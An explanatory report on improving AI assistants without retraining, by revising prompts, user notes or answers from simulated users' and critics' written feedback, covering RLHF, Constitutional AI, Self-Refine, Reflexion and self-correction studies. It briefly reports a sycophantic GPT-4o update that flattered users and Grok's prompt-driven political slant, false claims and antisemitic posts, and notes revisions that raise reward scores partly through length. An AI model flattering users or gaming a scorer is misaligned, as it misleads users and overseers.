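# Improving an AI assistant with simulated users and written feedback, without retraining

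## How text can change what an assistant does

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers usually improve an assistant by training the model further, which changes the model itself. They can also leave the model unchanged and edit the text it receives before a conversation begins. In one family of methods, mostly from 2023 or later, a second language model plays a user and talks to the assistant. A critic, which may be a model or a person, describes in words what went wrong. A model then uses that description to rewrite the assistant's answer, its instructions or its notes about the user, and the assistant continues from the new text.

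### Weights, training and the text in front

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and the numbers the model multiplies by are its weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. W stands for all of a model's weights.

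Training sets these numbers through a very long series of small corrections. Suppose a training text contains an email that closes with "Thanks", and the model, given everything before that word, assigns it a probability of 2 per cent. The loss L measures the miss: it is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is large when the probability is small. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast L would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient update moves every weight a small step against its entry:

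W_new = W − η · ∇L(W)

Here ∇L(W) is the gradient and η, the step size, is a small positive number. After the update, the model might give "Thanks" a probability of 2.1 per cent. Everyone who uses the model from then on gets the altered W, and nobody can tell what the change does just by comparing the billions of numbers before and after.

When training stops, W stays constant. The answers still vary, because they depend on the input as well. Write the assistant as

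p_W(answer | s, conversation)

which is the probability that a model with weights W gives a particular answer, given the conversation so far and the standing instructions s. The standing instructions are text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the assistant how to behave; developers often call them the system prompt. The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has the same division of labour. Training changes a and b, while new instructions change x. Throughout what follows, W stays fixed and only the text s changes.

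*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed how much the input alone can affect GPT-3's performance. The researchers gave the model each task either as a bare instruction or with worked examples, typically 10 to 100, without updating its weights. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose faster with model size when the input included examples.

There is also some theory about why this works. Each block of a transformer, the design behind current language models, first mixes information from earlier tokens into the present one and then multiplies the result by weight matrices. According to *Learning without training* (2025), running a block with the preceding text gives the same output as running it without that text but with a slightly different first matrix. The difference between the two matrices has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The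 stored weights don't actually change, and the effect ends when the text is removed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and checks it on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, leaving language models for later work. For a full-sized assistant, the equivalence is therefore a helpful way to think about the effect more than something researchers have measured.

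Evidence from a deployed product is cruder but easier to understand. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, using system prompts that xAI had written at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the mid-May prompt but named the left with a July prompt that called for "politically incorrect" answers. The steering was only partial, since by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

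### The loop in five steps

Suppose a user asks the assistant to write her emails. She wants short emails to colleagues and detailed ones to friends, but doesn't say so at the start. In a simulation, a language model plays this user. Her preference is the hidden goal z, which is included in the simulated user's instructions but not given to the assistant. An episode is one complete conversation, and episode k runs as follows:

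1. The assistant starts with standing instructions s_k. The initial text, s_1, may be empty.
2. The simulated user, acting on z, makes a request: an email to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved.
3. The two converse. Each of the assistant's answers comes from p_W(answer | s_k, conversation so far), and the whole exchange forms the transcript t_k. In this case the assistant produces four paragraphs, and the user replies that she would never send anything so long.
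4. A critic writes the feedback f_k. This can be no more than the user's own complaint, or it can be a separate assessment of the transcript.
5. A reviser R, usually also a language model, takes the old instructions, the transcript and the feedback and writes the next instructions: s_(k+1) = R(s_k, t_k, f_k). Episode k+1 begins with them, and with the same W.

After one episode the reviser might well write "Keep emails short." In the next episode the user wants to tell a friend about a holiday, gets a three-sentence email and complains again. The text now contains both halves of her preference for the first time, so s_3 is the earliest version that could state the rule correctly. The assistant can come to act on a preference in z only if the user shows it in the transcript or the feedback and the reviser then writes it into s.

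Noah Goodman of Stanford described a minimal version of this loop in April 2023, in which anyone could play the user. *Meta-Prompt*, a documentation page for the LangChain programming library, reproduces his description. The assistant begins with no instructions. After each episode, a model is given a fixed prompt to criticise the assistant's performance and then rewrite its instructions, with a warning that the assistant will not see the earlier conversation. In the worked example, a person playing the user asks for a systematic argument for always eating pasta with olives, objects that the answer is not a poem, then that it is not "piratey" enough, and finally declares the task failed. The revised instructions call for a systematic argument about pasta with olives "in the form of a poem or pirate-speak". The second episode succeeds on its third attempt, but the revision has two faults that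 matter for more serious tasks: it turned two demands into alternatives, and it wrote one request about pasta into the instructions that precede every conversation.

The main attraction of simulation is that the experimenter can run as many episodes as they like with a simulated user who keeps the same z, although how useful this repetition is depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a person. Real deployments may allow only one attempt at each task. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, studies this single-attempt setting.

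Most versions of the loop rely on an ordinary model as the reviser, which works out from the feedback what to change. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) instead trains the reviser, rewarding each edit by the improvement that follows it. A reviser with 4 billion weights trained this way outperformed larger models without this training, and it could also guide other models without more training. So "no retraining" means that the assistant's weights stay the same, but other models in the loop may have had special training.

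### What a revision changes, and for how long

The smallest change feedback can make is to a single answer. For example, a user might object that a four-paragraph answer is too long, and the assistant rewrites it in two sentences. The objection and the rewrite stay in the conversation, so they can influence later answers there, but they have no effect after it ends.

A change to the standing instructions lasts until somebody replaces them, and it applies to everyone who uses the assistant under them. This suits a norm that a whole group shares. It suits the email user poorly, because "short to colleagues, detailed to friends" would also apply to people who like to send their colleagues long briefings.

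Notes about a user sit between the two. The system stores a line such as "prefers short emails to colleagues" and adds it to the input when that person returns. In the notation, the notes are a part of s that differs from user to user. They can last as long as the user's account, but they have an effect only when the system finds the right ones and adds them to the input. *Position* (2026) describes how, in systems that merely append notes and look them up, the input tends to fill and the search tends to return irrelevant entries as experience accumulates.

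### Two approaches that do change the weights

The standard way to use people's reactions to change an assistant's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce highly scored outputs more often and poorly scored ones less often. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a contractor would like a given answer. The researchers then used gradient updates on a further 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's scores for the assistant.

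Evaluators preferred the result to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a prompt of helpful examples in 71 per cent. The prompt thus closed part of the gap between plain GPT-3 and the trained model. However, this comparison used one fixed prompt, on a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The assistants in the five-step loop have normally had such training already, and the loop depends on it because a model that follows instructions badly gains little from better ones. RLHF does not tailor a model to one person. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The email user's habit would be reflected in W only to the extent that those people shared it.

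Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, replaces much of the human labelling with a short list of written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used around ten, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. In the first stage, the researchers give a model a request designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complies. They then instruct it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds, they train a model on the final versions. In a later stage, a model judges pairs of answers by the principles, and its judgements replace human rankings of harmfulness in otherwise ordinary RLHF. Human rankings are still used for helpfulness.

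Like the five-step loop, the first stage of Constitutional AI uses written criticism to guide a revision, but the two use the result differently. *ANCHOR* (2026) distinguishes critique-and-revision methods that then train on the revisions, such as Constitutional AI, from those that stop at the revised text, such as Self-Refine. Constitutional AI changes W and keeps its principles fixed, whereas the loop changes the written rules and keeps W fixed. Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tried the latter idea in *Social Contract AI* by inferring a group's rules from the behavior of simulated users.

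The two kinds of change can be combined. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) updates the weights while also evolving several competing system prompts. Such combinations are outside this report's scope because either change could be the source of an improvement.

### The reasons offered for leaving the weights alone

The most obvious reason to edit s rather than W is that companies selling the use of their strongest models generally keep W private, so a customer can write s but cannot compute a gradient. However, some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, and other developers publish their weights.

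Advocates also say this approach needs little data. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, whereas text can be revised after a single conversation. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a prompt-rewriting method that beat reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. That comparison comes from benchmark tasks, where a program can often check the answer. No program can check an email against a user's taste that way, and a rule like "Keep emails short" may be wrong when it is drawn from one conversation.

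The evidence that text can change an assistant quickly is stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to the reward signals used in training, including thumbs-up ratings from users. The company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025), put some of the blame on the system message that had accompanied the launch. If he is right, text helped cause the problem as well as providing the quickest remedy. The speed of text edits also makes harmful changes easier. The Decoder reports that in May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, inserted a passage about "white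 genocide" in South Africa into Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people can inspect and understand changes made in text, and that one model's instructions can work for another. For example, anyone can read "Keep emails to colleagues short" and delete it. But instructions grow when a model revises them many times, and *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes its final instructions as "a checklist of don'ts". Reading a line also doesn't reveal what effect it will have. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI had to experiment with its instructions to find the lines responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of those lines was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

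All of these reasons depend on a model with fixed weights being able to make good use of criticism. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that leading models struggled to do this on hard reasoning problems. They addressed the problem by training the models to learn from feedback, which changes the weights, W.

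## How a simulated user is built and what feedback it gives

In a simulation, the reviser learns about the user only from what the simulated user writes or does, or from a critic who has read the conversation. The design of the simulated user therefore limits what the reviser can learn. Most designs combine a hidden goal, a profile of the person, rules for the conversation and a signal that ends it.

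### The four parts

The hidden goal z can be a task or a preference. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use short summaries of what real users wanted, such as converting a website to a PDF. The email user's z is a preference that applies to every email she asks for. The developer also has to decide how much detail z should include. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found in early trials that they could not direct a simulator towards a task if it had no goal, and that a simulator with a complete goal just repeated it. They settled on summaries that give the overall aim and leave out the details.

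A profile describes the person rather than the task. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, generated about 2,000 personas, each a list of features such as seniority, attitude to risk and preferred answer length. Their software hides some features at random, because nobody has a complete record of a real person, and a model turns the rest into instructions for the simulated user. The simulated user doesn't always follow these instructions. One published persona prefers very short queries, but the third message in its conversation is more than 70 words long.

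The rules of conversation control how much of z the simulated user reveals, and when. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which tests whether assistants ask good questions, has strict rules. The simulated user holds a set of separate facts and reveals one only when the assistant's question matches it. For example, the user answers a question about spending with only the budget, and briefly deflects any question that matches no fact, without giving clues. These rules make the test repeatable, but they also mean the user never volunteers anything.

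Finally, the simulated user needs a way to end the conversation. In Suh and colleagues' design, it outputs a special marker when it has finished, and the software ends the conversation after five user messages if the marker hasn't appeared. In their data, 91 per cent of real conversations have five or fewer user messages. Unlike a simulated user that outputs the marker, one that reaches the limit may still have had a complaint to make.

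### Keeping the goal from the assistant

The developer keeps z out of the assistant's input so that the assistant has something to learn from the feedback. If z were in the input, the assistant would only have to follow an instruction. Hiding z also matches real use, where a preference is missing from the input until the user expresses it.

The simulated user can still leak the goal to the assistant. According to *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, such a leak makes the task much easier and undermines the evaluation. The benchmark therefore hides the preferences from the simulated user as well, and gives it a fixed to-do list to work through. This prevents the leak, but a user built this way could not complain about a four-paragraph email, because its instructions don't include a dislike of long emails.

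A judge can safely see z if it only produces a score for the experimenter. Suh and colleagues' judges see z so that they can assess whether an answer served the user's aim. A critic that sees z can leak it, because the reviser reads the criticism. After a single email to a colleague, the critic could write that this user likes short emails to colleagues and detailed ones to friends. The reviser would then put the whole rule into the new instructions when the user had shown only half of it. An experiment that gives the critic z needs to restrict the criticism to what the transcript supports, or it will overstate how fast the loop learns.

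### Three ways to build one

Dialogue researchers built user simulators long before ChatGPT, mainly to train and test systems for narrow tasks. The best-known early design, from 2007, kept the user's pending actions on a stack and used hand-written rules to choose the next one. Developers could control such a simulator closely but had to write new rules for each new subject, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *MUSE*. Later simulators learned their behaviour from recorded dialogues, often with neural networks. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls role-play by a general chat model the dominant approach today.

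**Role-play by instruction.** Suh and colleagues built role-played simulators in three steps, each meant to make them more realistic. They used these simulators to train assistants by reinforcement learning, which changes W, but the same simulators could play the user in a loop that edits only text.

The first version of the simulated user receives an intent and an instruction to act as a human user. At each turn it writes a summary of the assistant's current solution, its own reasoning about what to say next, and the message. It also has guidelines to save effort, start with vague demands and make occasional mistakes.

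The second version keeps these instructions but takes the opening message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This works because the simulated user's intent comes from the same conversation. A developer who invents a preference, such as the email user's, may have no real opening message to match it.

The third version adds a persona, picked at random for each conversation. One persona asks side questions that the assistant cannot answer, another is impatient and replies "just guess", and another misspells roughly one word in five. The personas change how the user talks, not what she wants. But they also replace the default guidelines, one of which tells the simulated user to mention personal preferences, so changing the persona can affect how much of z the user reveals, as well as her tone.

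**Fine-tuning on real users' messages.** Developers normally train an assistant to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues "flip" the data and train a model to predict the user's side. GPT-4o first summarised the user's intent z in each WildChat conversation. Training then lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_t log P_θ(u_t | z, u_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), a_(t−1))

where u_t is the user's message at turn t, a_t is the assistant's answer and θ stands for the simulator's weights. The assistant's own weights W play no part. After the assistant's final answer, the correct "message" is the end marker, so the model also learns when people leave.

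About 344,000 conversations produced roughly a million training examples this way, and no user appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers built UserLM-8b from a model without assistant training because it fitted users' messages better than a model already trained as an assistant. To check that the intent steers UserLM-8b, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On real messages from a separate dataset, supplying the intent cut perplexity from 14.92 to 7.42.

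Suh and colleagues used the same method with a larger model and 268,636 WildChat conversations. They first removed conversations whose openings contained phrases that recurred more than 100 times, a sign that people had copied and pasted them. Their simulator also starts from a real opening message. When it repeats its previous message, the software samples again with more randomness.

A fine-tuned simulator is harder to control than a role-played one. When Naous and colleagues simulated coding and maths conversations, UserLM-8b added demands that were not in its intent at a rate of 43.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for GPT-4o playing the user. Real users also add demands, but in an experiment with a known z, the reviser might write an invented demand into the assistant's instructions, and the experimenter would have no goal to check it against. UserLM-8b also imitates a broad range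 of users. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator struggles with long, detailed instructions, so it would probably follow a detailed personal profile poorly.

**Grounding in one person's record.** A developer can also start from one individual's answers to an interview, or from that person's past conversations. Liu and colleagues do the latter in *MUSE*, using a single real conversation for each profile:

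1. A model extracts a first profile from the conversation.
2. A simulated user with that profile talks to an assistant. The assistant has the original conversation as a guide, so that it behaves roughly as the original assistant did.
3. A reasoning model compares the simulated conversation with the real one, describes where the user's behaviour differs and rewrites the profile.
4. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

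This is the same loop of criticism and revision, applied to the simulated user's instructions instead of the assistant's. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the resulting profiles and conversations, 9,776 of them in Chinese across six subject areas.

A profile that reproduces one conversation may still be wrong about the next. If the email user wrote only to colleagues in the recorded session, the best-fitting profile would include a preference for short emails but nothing about friends. For one of their test sets, Ma and colleagues instead asked 99 recruits to edit the simulated user's messages to fit an assigned profile. The edits make the wording more human, but the preferences still come from the profile, not the person editing.

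### Five forms of feedback

Users can give feedback in an ordinary next reply, with no extra effort. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such replies into praise, a rephrased request, a complaint without a correction, a complaint with a correction, and a request for something missing. In the 109 real conversations the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Some of the praise was a poor guide to quality, because users were praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

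It is hard to tell whether an ordinary reply is feedback. A user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a chart may be correcting a mistake or just moving on to the next step. GPT-4o-mini, given worked examples in its prompt, identified only 36 per cent of the replies that the researchers had marked as feedback. A stronger model may do better, but any reviser that works from ordinary replies must first decide which ones are feedback.

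A critique states what went wrong and often how to fix it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, argue that a developer can learn very little from a bare score such as 0.6 about why a simulated user was too polite or how to correct it. They trained a model on both scores and written criticism, and it beat a version trained on scores alone in eight of ten tests. Their method changes the model's weights, so the result only indirectly supports using critiques to revise text. A critique can also be wrong about why something failed, particularly when someone other than the user writes it.

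An edit shows the exact wording a user wants, but not why they want it. When a user chooses between answers and explains why, the reason can be clear, but the chosen answer may still be unsatisfactory. In Suh and colleagues' study, 283 people compared two answers at each turn, chose one and explained their choice. One participant chose an answer for being slightly longer, "which is what i was aiming for". Another preferred the clear and simple answer but thought it would "need one more round". A record of the choice alone would have included this preference but not the complaint.

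Actions, such as accepting an offer, don't explain why the user took them. *Bsmooth* (2016) examined whether people who accept a default choice in a data retrieval system are satisfied with it or merely indifferent. It found that about 5 per cent of acceptances reflected a "lazy" effect, although accepted defaults still worked nearly as well as explicit feedback. The study covered a narrow search task, and people can be partly satisfied with an email in many more ways.

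The table shows the email user's reaction in each form after the assistant writes four paragraphs to tell her colleague Sam that a meeting has moved.

| Form | The user's reaction | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | "I'd never send anything that long." | The email is too long | The right length, and whether Sam being a colleague matters |
| Explicit critique | "Too long for a colleague. Two sentences with the new time would do. The tone is fine." | The fault, the remedy and what to keep | What she wants for other readers |
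| Edit of the draft | She cuts it to "Hi Sam, we're now meeting at 3 on Thursday. See you there." | An email she would send | Whether she was cutting length, apologies or formality |
| Choice with a reason | She picks a two-paragraph draft over the original: "Sam only needs the time." | Which draft is better, and why | Whether two paragraphs is still too long |
| Action | The assistant offers a shorter version and she clicks "accept" | She was willing to take the shorter version | Whether she cares, and why |

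None of these reactions reveals her full preference. Suppose the reviser considers four possible rules: short or detailed emails to colleagues, combined with short or detailed emails to friends. If all four are equally likely, identifying the right one takes two bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities. Her ordinary reply eliminates the two rules with detailed emails to colleagues, so it provides one bit. The edit and the choice add detail about Sam's email but nothing about emails to friends. The critique mentions the colleague, which suggests that other readers might need something else. Clicking "accept" provides less than one bit, since she might have accepted a shorter version without caring about length. Learning the rest requires another episode with a different reader, or an assistant that asks her.

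### When silence counts as approval

Many conversations end without any of these reactions, so it is tempting to treat the ending itself as feedback. Ma and colleagues do this when they label their synthetic data:

y_t = 1 − I[follow-up at t]

The indicator I is 1 if the simulated user sends a follow-up request or correction after answer t, and 0 otherwise. A turn without a follow-up therefore gets the positive label, y_t = 1.

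Inside the simulation the rule is consistent, because the researchers program the simulated user to continue when it is dissatisfied and to stop when it is satisfied. Real users don't have to behave that way. Let p be the share of answers that satisfy the user, a the probability that a satisfied user leaves without another message, and b the probability that a dissatisfied user does. Bayes' rule gives

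P(satisfied | silence) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

In the simulation, dissatisfied users never leave quietly (b = 0), so silence always means satisfaction. Suppose instead, for illustration, that half of all answers satisfy the user, and that 90 per cent of satisfied users (a = 0.9) and 50 per cent of dissatisfied users (b = 0.5) leave quietly. Then only 64 per cent of silent users are satisfied. If a and b were equal, the reviser could learn nothing from silence about whether users were satisfied.

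Ma and colleagues had people check the labels and reported 89.33 per cent agreement. These people were asked whether the user would be likely to continue with follow-up questions or corrections. Their answers support the predictions of whether a user would continue or stop, but do not show whether a user who stops is satisfied.

Other researchers have interpreted the same behaviour the opposite way. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists stopping or abandoning a conversation among the signs of dissatisfaction with a conversational assistant. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested the idea that a reply is a good sign because it shows the user wants to continue. Selecting messages by that signal produced the most controversial messages of any signal tested, possibly because people respond to provocation.

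A user's silence is most misleading when complaining takes more effort than fixing the problem, or when the user can't see the problem. The email user might copy the four paragraphs into her mail program, delete three of them and never come back. She might give up and write the email herself, or fail to notice that the assistant got the new time wrong. In each case, a reviser following the rule would keep the instructions that produced the bad email.

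A follow-up is equally ambiguous. In one of Ma and colleagues' sample conversations, the simulated user replies that a revised review is "closer, thanks" and asks for further changes, so the rule labels the answer negative even though the revision was an improvement. Their personas also include a tendency to ask follow-up questions. Silence is more reliable as feedback when the system also records what the user did next, such as sending the email unchanged. Otherwise, it is safer to record silence as missing feedback.

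### Faults that spoil the signal

A role-played simulator often gives away its goal in its opening message, even when its instructions forbid it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested a model on 100 goals from a dataset of task-based dialogues, with instructions to reveal each goal gradually. The model scored 1.30 for the pacing of information. Adding a "role vector", a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activity as it wrote raised the score to 3.08 at the strongest setting. This suggests that the habit comes from the model's training as an assistant, which instructions alone do not fully override. If the email user opens with her complete rule, an assistant that copies it down will look as good as one that could have worked it out from her reactions.

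A simulator can also reveal its preferences at a sensible pace but state them too completely. People often react to a particular email without having put the general rule into words. The default guidelines in Suh and colleagues' role-play prompt may encourage overly complete statements, because they tell the simulated user to be vague at first but also to mention preferences, such as "I prefer short answers". Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that the fine-tuned UserLM-8b also put more specific details into its messages than people did.

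The remaining fault is drift, in which the simulated user starts to behave like an assistant. In a test by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its role in only 39 per cent of cases and tried to answer its own question in the rest. In another test, the assistant proposed a different topic, and GPT-4o abandoned its original aim in 29 per cent of cases. An email user with this weakness might object to the four paragraphs, then agree that they are fine after the assistant defends them. Her feedback would then contradict z, and the reviser couldn't detect this.

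Drift also affects when conversations end. Assistant training rewards models for being helpful whenever the other party writes, and a role-played user tends to keep chatting after a person would have left. Naous and colleagues scored how well each simulator predicted the real end of a conversation. GPT-4o scored 1.38 out of 100 and UserLM-8b scored 63.54. If a rule counts silence as approval, a simulated user that keeps talking for no reason causes good answers to be labeled as negative examples.

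## Revising one answer or attempt after criticism

The most direct way to use criticism is to rewrite the answer it refers to and leave the standing instructions s unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about 10 per cent of 159,134 queries in WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, were requests for some kind of revision. Some of these users named the fault, while others just asked for a better version and left the model to work out what was wrong.

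### Draft, criticism and rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. For a request x, the procedure is:

1. The model writes a draft, y_0.
2. The same model, now with a prompt that asks for criticism, reads x and the draft and writes feedback, f_0.
3. The model reads x, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version, y_1.
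4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the model reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. The last version is the answer.

Each rewrite takes all the earlier versions and criticism as input, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake:

y_(t+1) = M(x, y_0, f_0, …, y_t, f_t)

Here M is the model, whose weights are fixed, and t is the round number. The prompts also include examples of good feedback, each of which points to a specific phrase and suggests how to fix it.

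Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with the leading models of early 2023. The gains were largest where quality was a matter of judgement. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a dialogue, the revised reply won 74.6 per cent of comparisons and the first draft 25.4 per cent. When it wrote a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, its coverage score rose from 15 to 45 per cent. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36 per cent. Its score on school maths problems barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent.

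ChatGPT missed most of its own mistakes, which explains the maths result. Acting as its own critic, it wrote "everything looks good" about 94 per cent of the time. Its first answers were wrong on about 25 per cent of the problems, so even if every complaint was justified, it approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

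Specific criticism also helped more than generic criticism, at least for some tasks. At reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it rewrote without feedback. For speeding up programs, the three scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

### Trying again after a failure

While Self-Refine revises one piece of text, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies written criticism to whole attempts at a task, including tasks that require a series of actions. After each attempt, an evaluator decides whether it failed. If it did, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The software adds this reflection to the model's input for the next attempt at the same task. It usually keeps only the last one to three reflections because the input has limited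 space.

In one example, the model has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. It picks up the mug, goes looking for a lamp, and fails. In its reflection, it writes that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have found the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it goes straight to that desk and succeeds.

The evaluator used a different signal for each kind of task. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the simulation reports when a chore is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as failed if the model repeated an action more than three times with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, software compared the model's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and ran its program against them.

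With the rule and the reflections, the model completed 130 of 134 chores over 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than when it retried without reflections. GPT-4's score rose from 39 to 51 per cent on 100 HotPotQA questions, which it answered with access to Wikipedia, and from 80 to 91 per cent on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. On another Python set, its score fell from 80 to 77 per cent. The model often stopped too early on that set because 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed its own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval.

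One experiment measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent on the first try and 68 per cent with both tests and reflections. With tests alone, it stayed at 60 per cent. With reflections alone, it dropped to 52 per cent, because it had no way to identify programs that were already correct and edited those too. Written criticism therefore helped only when the model had some evidence that it had failed.

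Reflections didn't help on WebShop, where the model shops online for a customer with particular requirements. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the model showed no sign of improving. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a home-automation system that stores up to three reflections.

### Turning a ranking into criticism

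A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, normally serves to train an assistant. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, used one to revise answers instead, with the assistant's weights fixed. For each question:

1. The assistant writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The assistant compares the answer with the highest score to the one with the lowest, and explains in words why the first is better.
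3. It turns this explanation into suggestions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers from the suggestions. The reward model scores them and adds them to the pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the best and worst answers in the pool. At the end, the software returns the answer with the highest score.

The researchers call the explanation a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient" by analogy with training, although the method doesn't calculate a gradient. They ran two rounds for the benchmark results, producing 15 answers per question, and up to five rounds to see how the scores changed. Scores improved most in the first round.

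The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had been trained on example answers but not on people's preferences. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the method raised its win rate from 44.1 to 70.5 per cent. It also raised the win rate of Meta's own version, which had preference training, from 59.0 to 69.5 per cent. The researchers then compared the method with a simpler way to use a reward model, sampling many answers and picking the best. An evaluator based on GPT-4 preferred the revised answers to the best of 60 samples 57.5 per cent of the time.

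Part of the improvement may come from length. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the first model's plain win rate more than doubled, from 16.8 to 39.5 per cent, but the win rate corrected for judges' preference for longer answers rose only from 27.8 to 33.2 per cent. One published example also suggests that length played a part. When asked how to find water in the desert, the assistant criticised the low-scoring answer as oversimplified and suggested adding more examples. Quality can also fall while the score rises, as described in "What happens when the critic rewards the wrong thing".

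These methods work only if the assistant follows instructions well. When Li and colleagues tried a model with 8 billion weights, its reward scores fell from round to round. Later work, such as *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025), also uses textual gradients to revise answers without retraining.

### The case against self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used reasoning problems to examine why a model would make a mistake in the first place if it could find the mistake afterwards. They first repeated earlier experiments in which software checked each answer against the true one and stopped the revisions as soon as the model was right. Then they removed the check, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds.

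| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised, no outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

A little algebra shows why the check matters so much. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, b the probability that a revision spoils a right answer, and c the probability that it repairs a wrong one. The share of right answers after revision is

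A′ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c

so revision helps only if (1 − A)c is greater than A·b. Stopping at the right answer makes b zero, and then revision can't do any harm. Without the check, GPT-4 starts the maths test at A = 0.955, so it would have to repair a wrong answer about 21 times as readily as it spoils a right one just to break even. A good model has few mistakes to repair and many right answers to lose.

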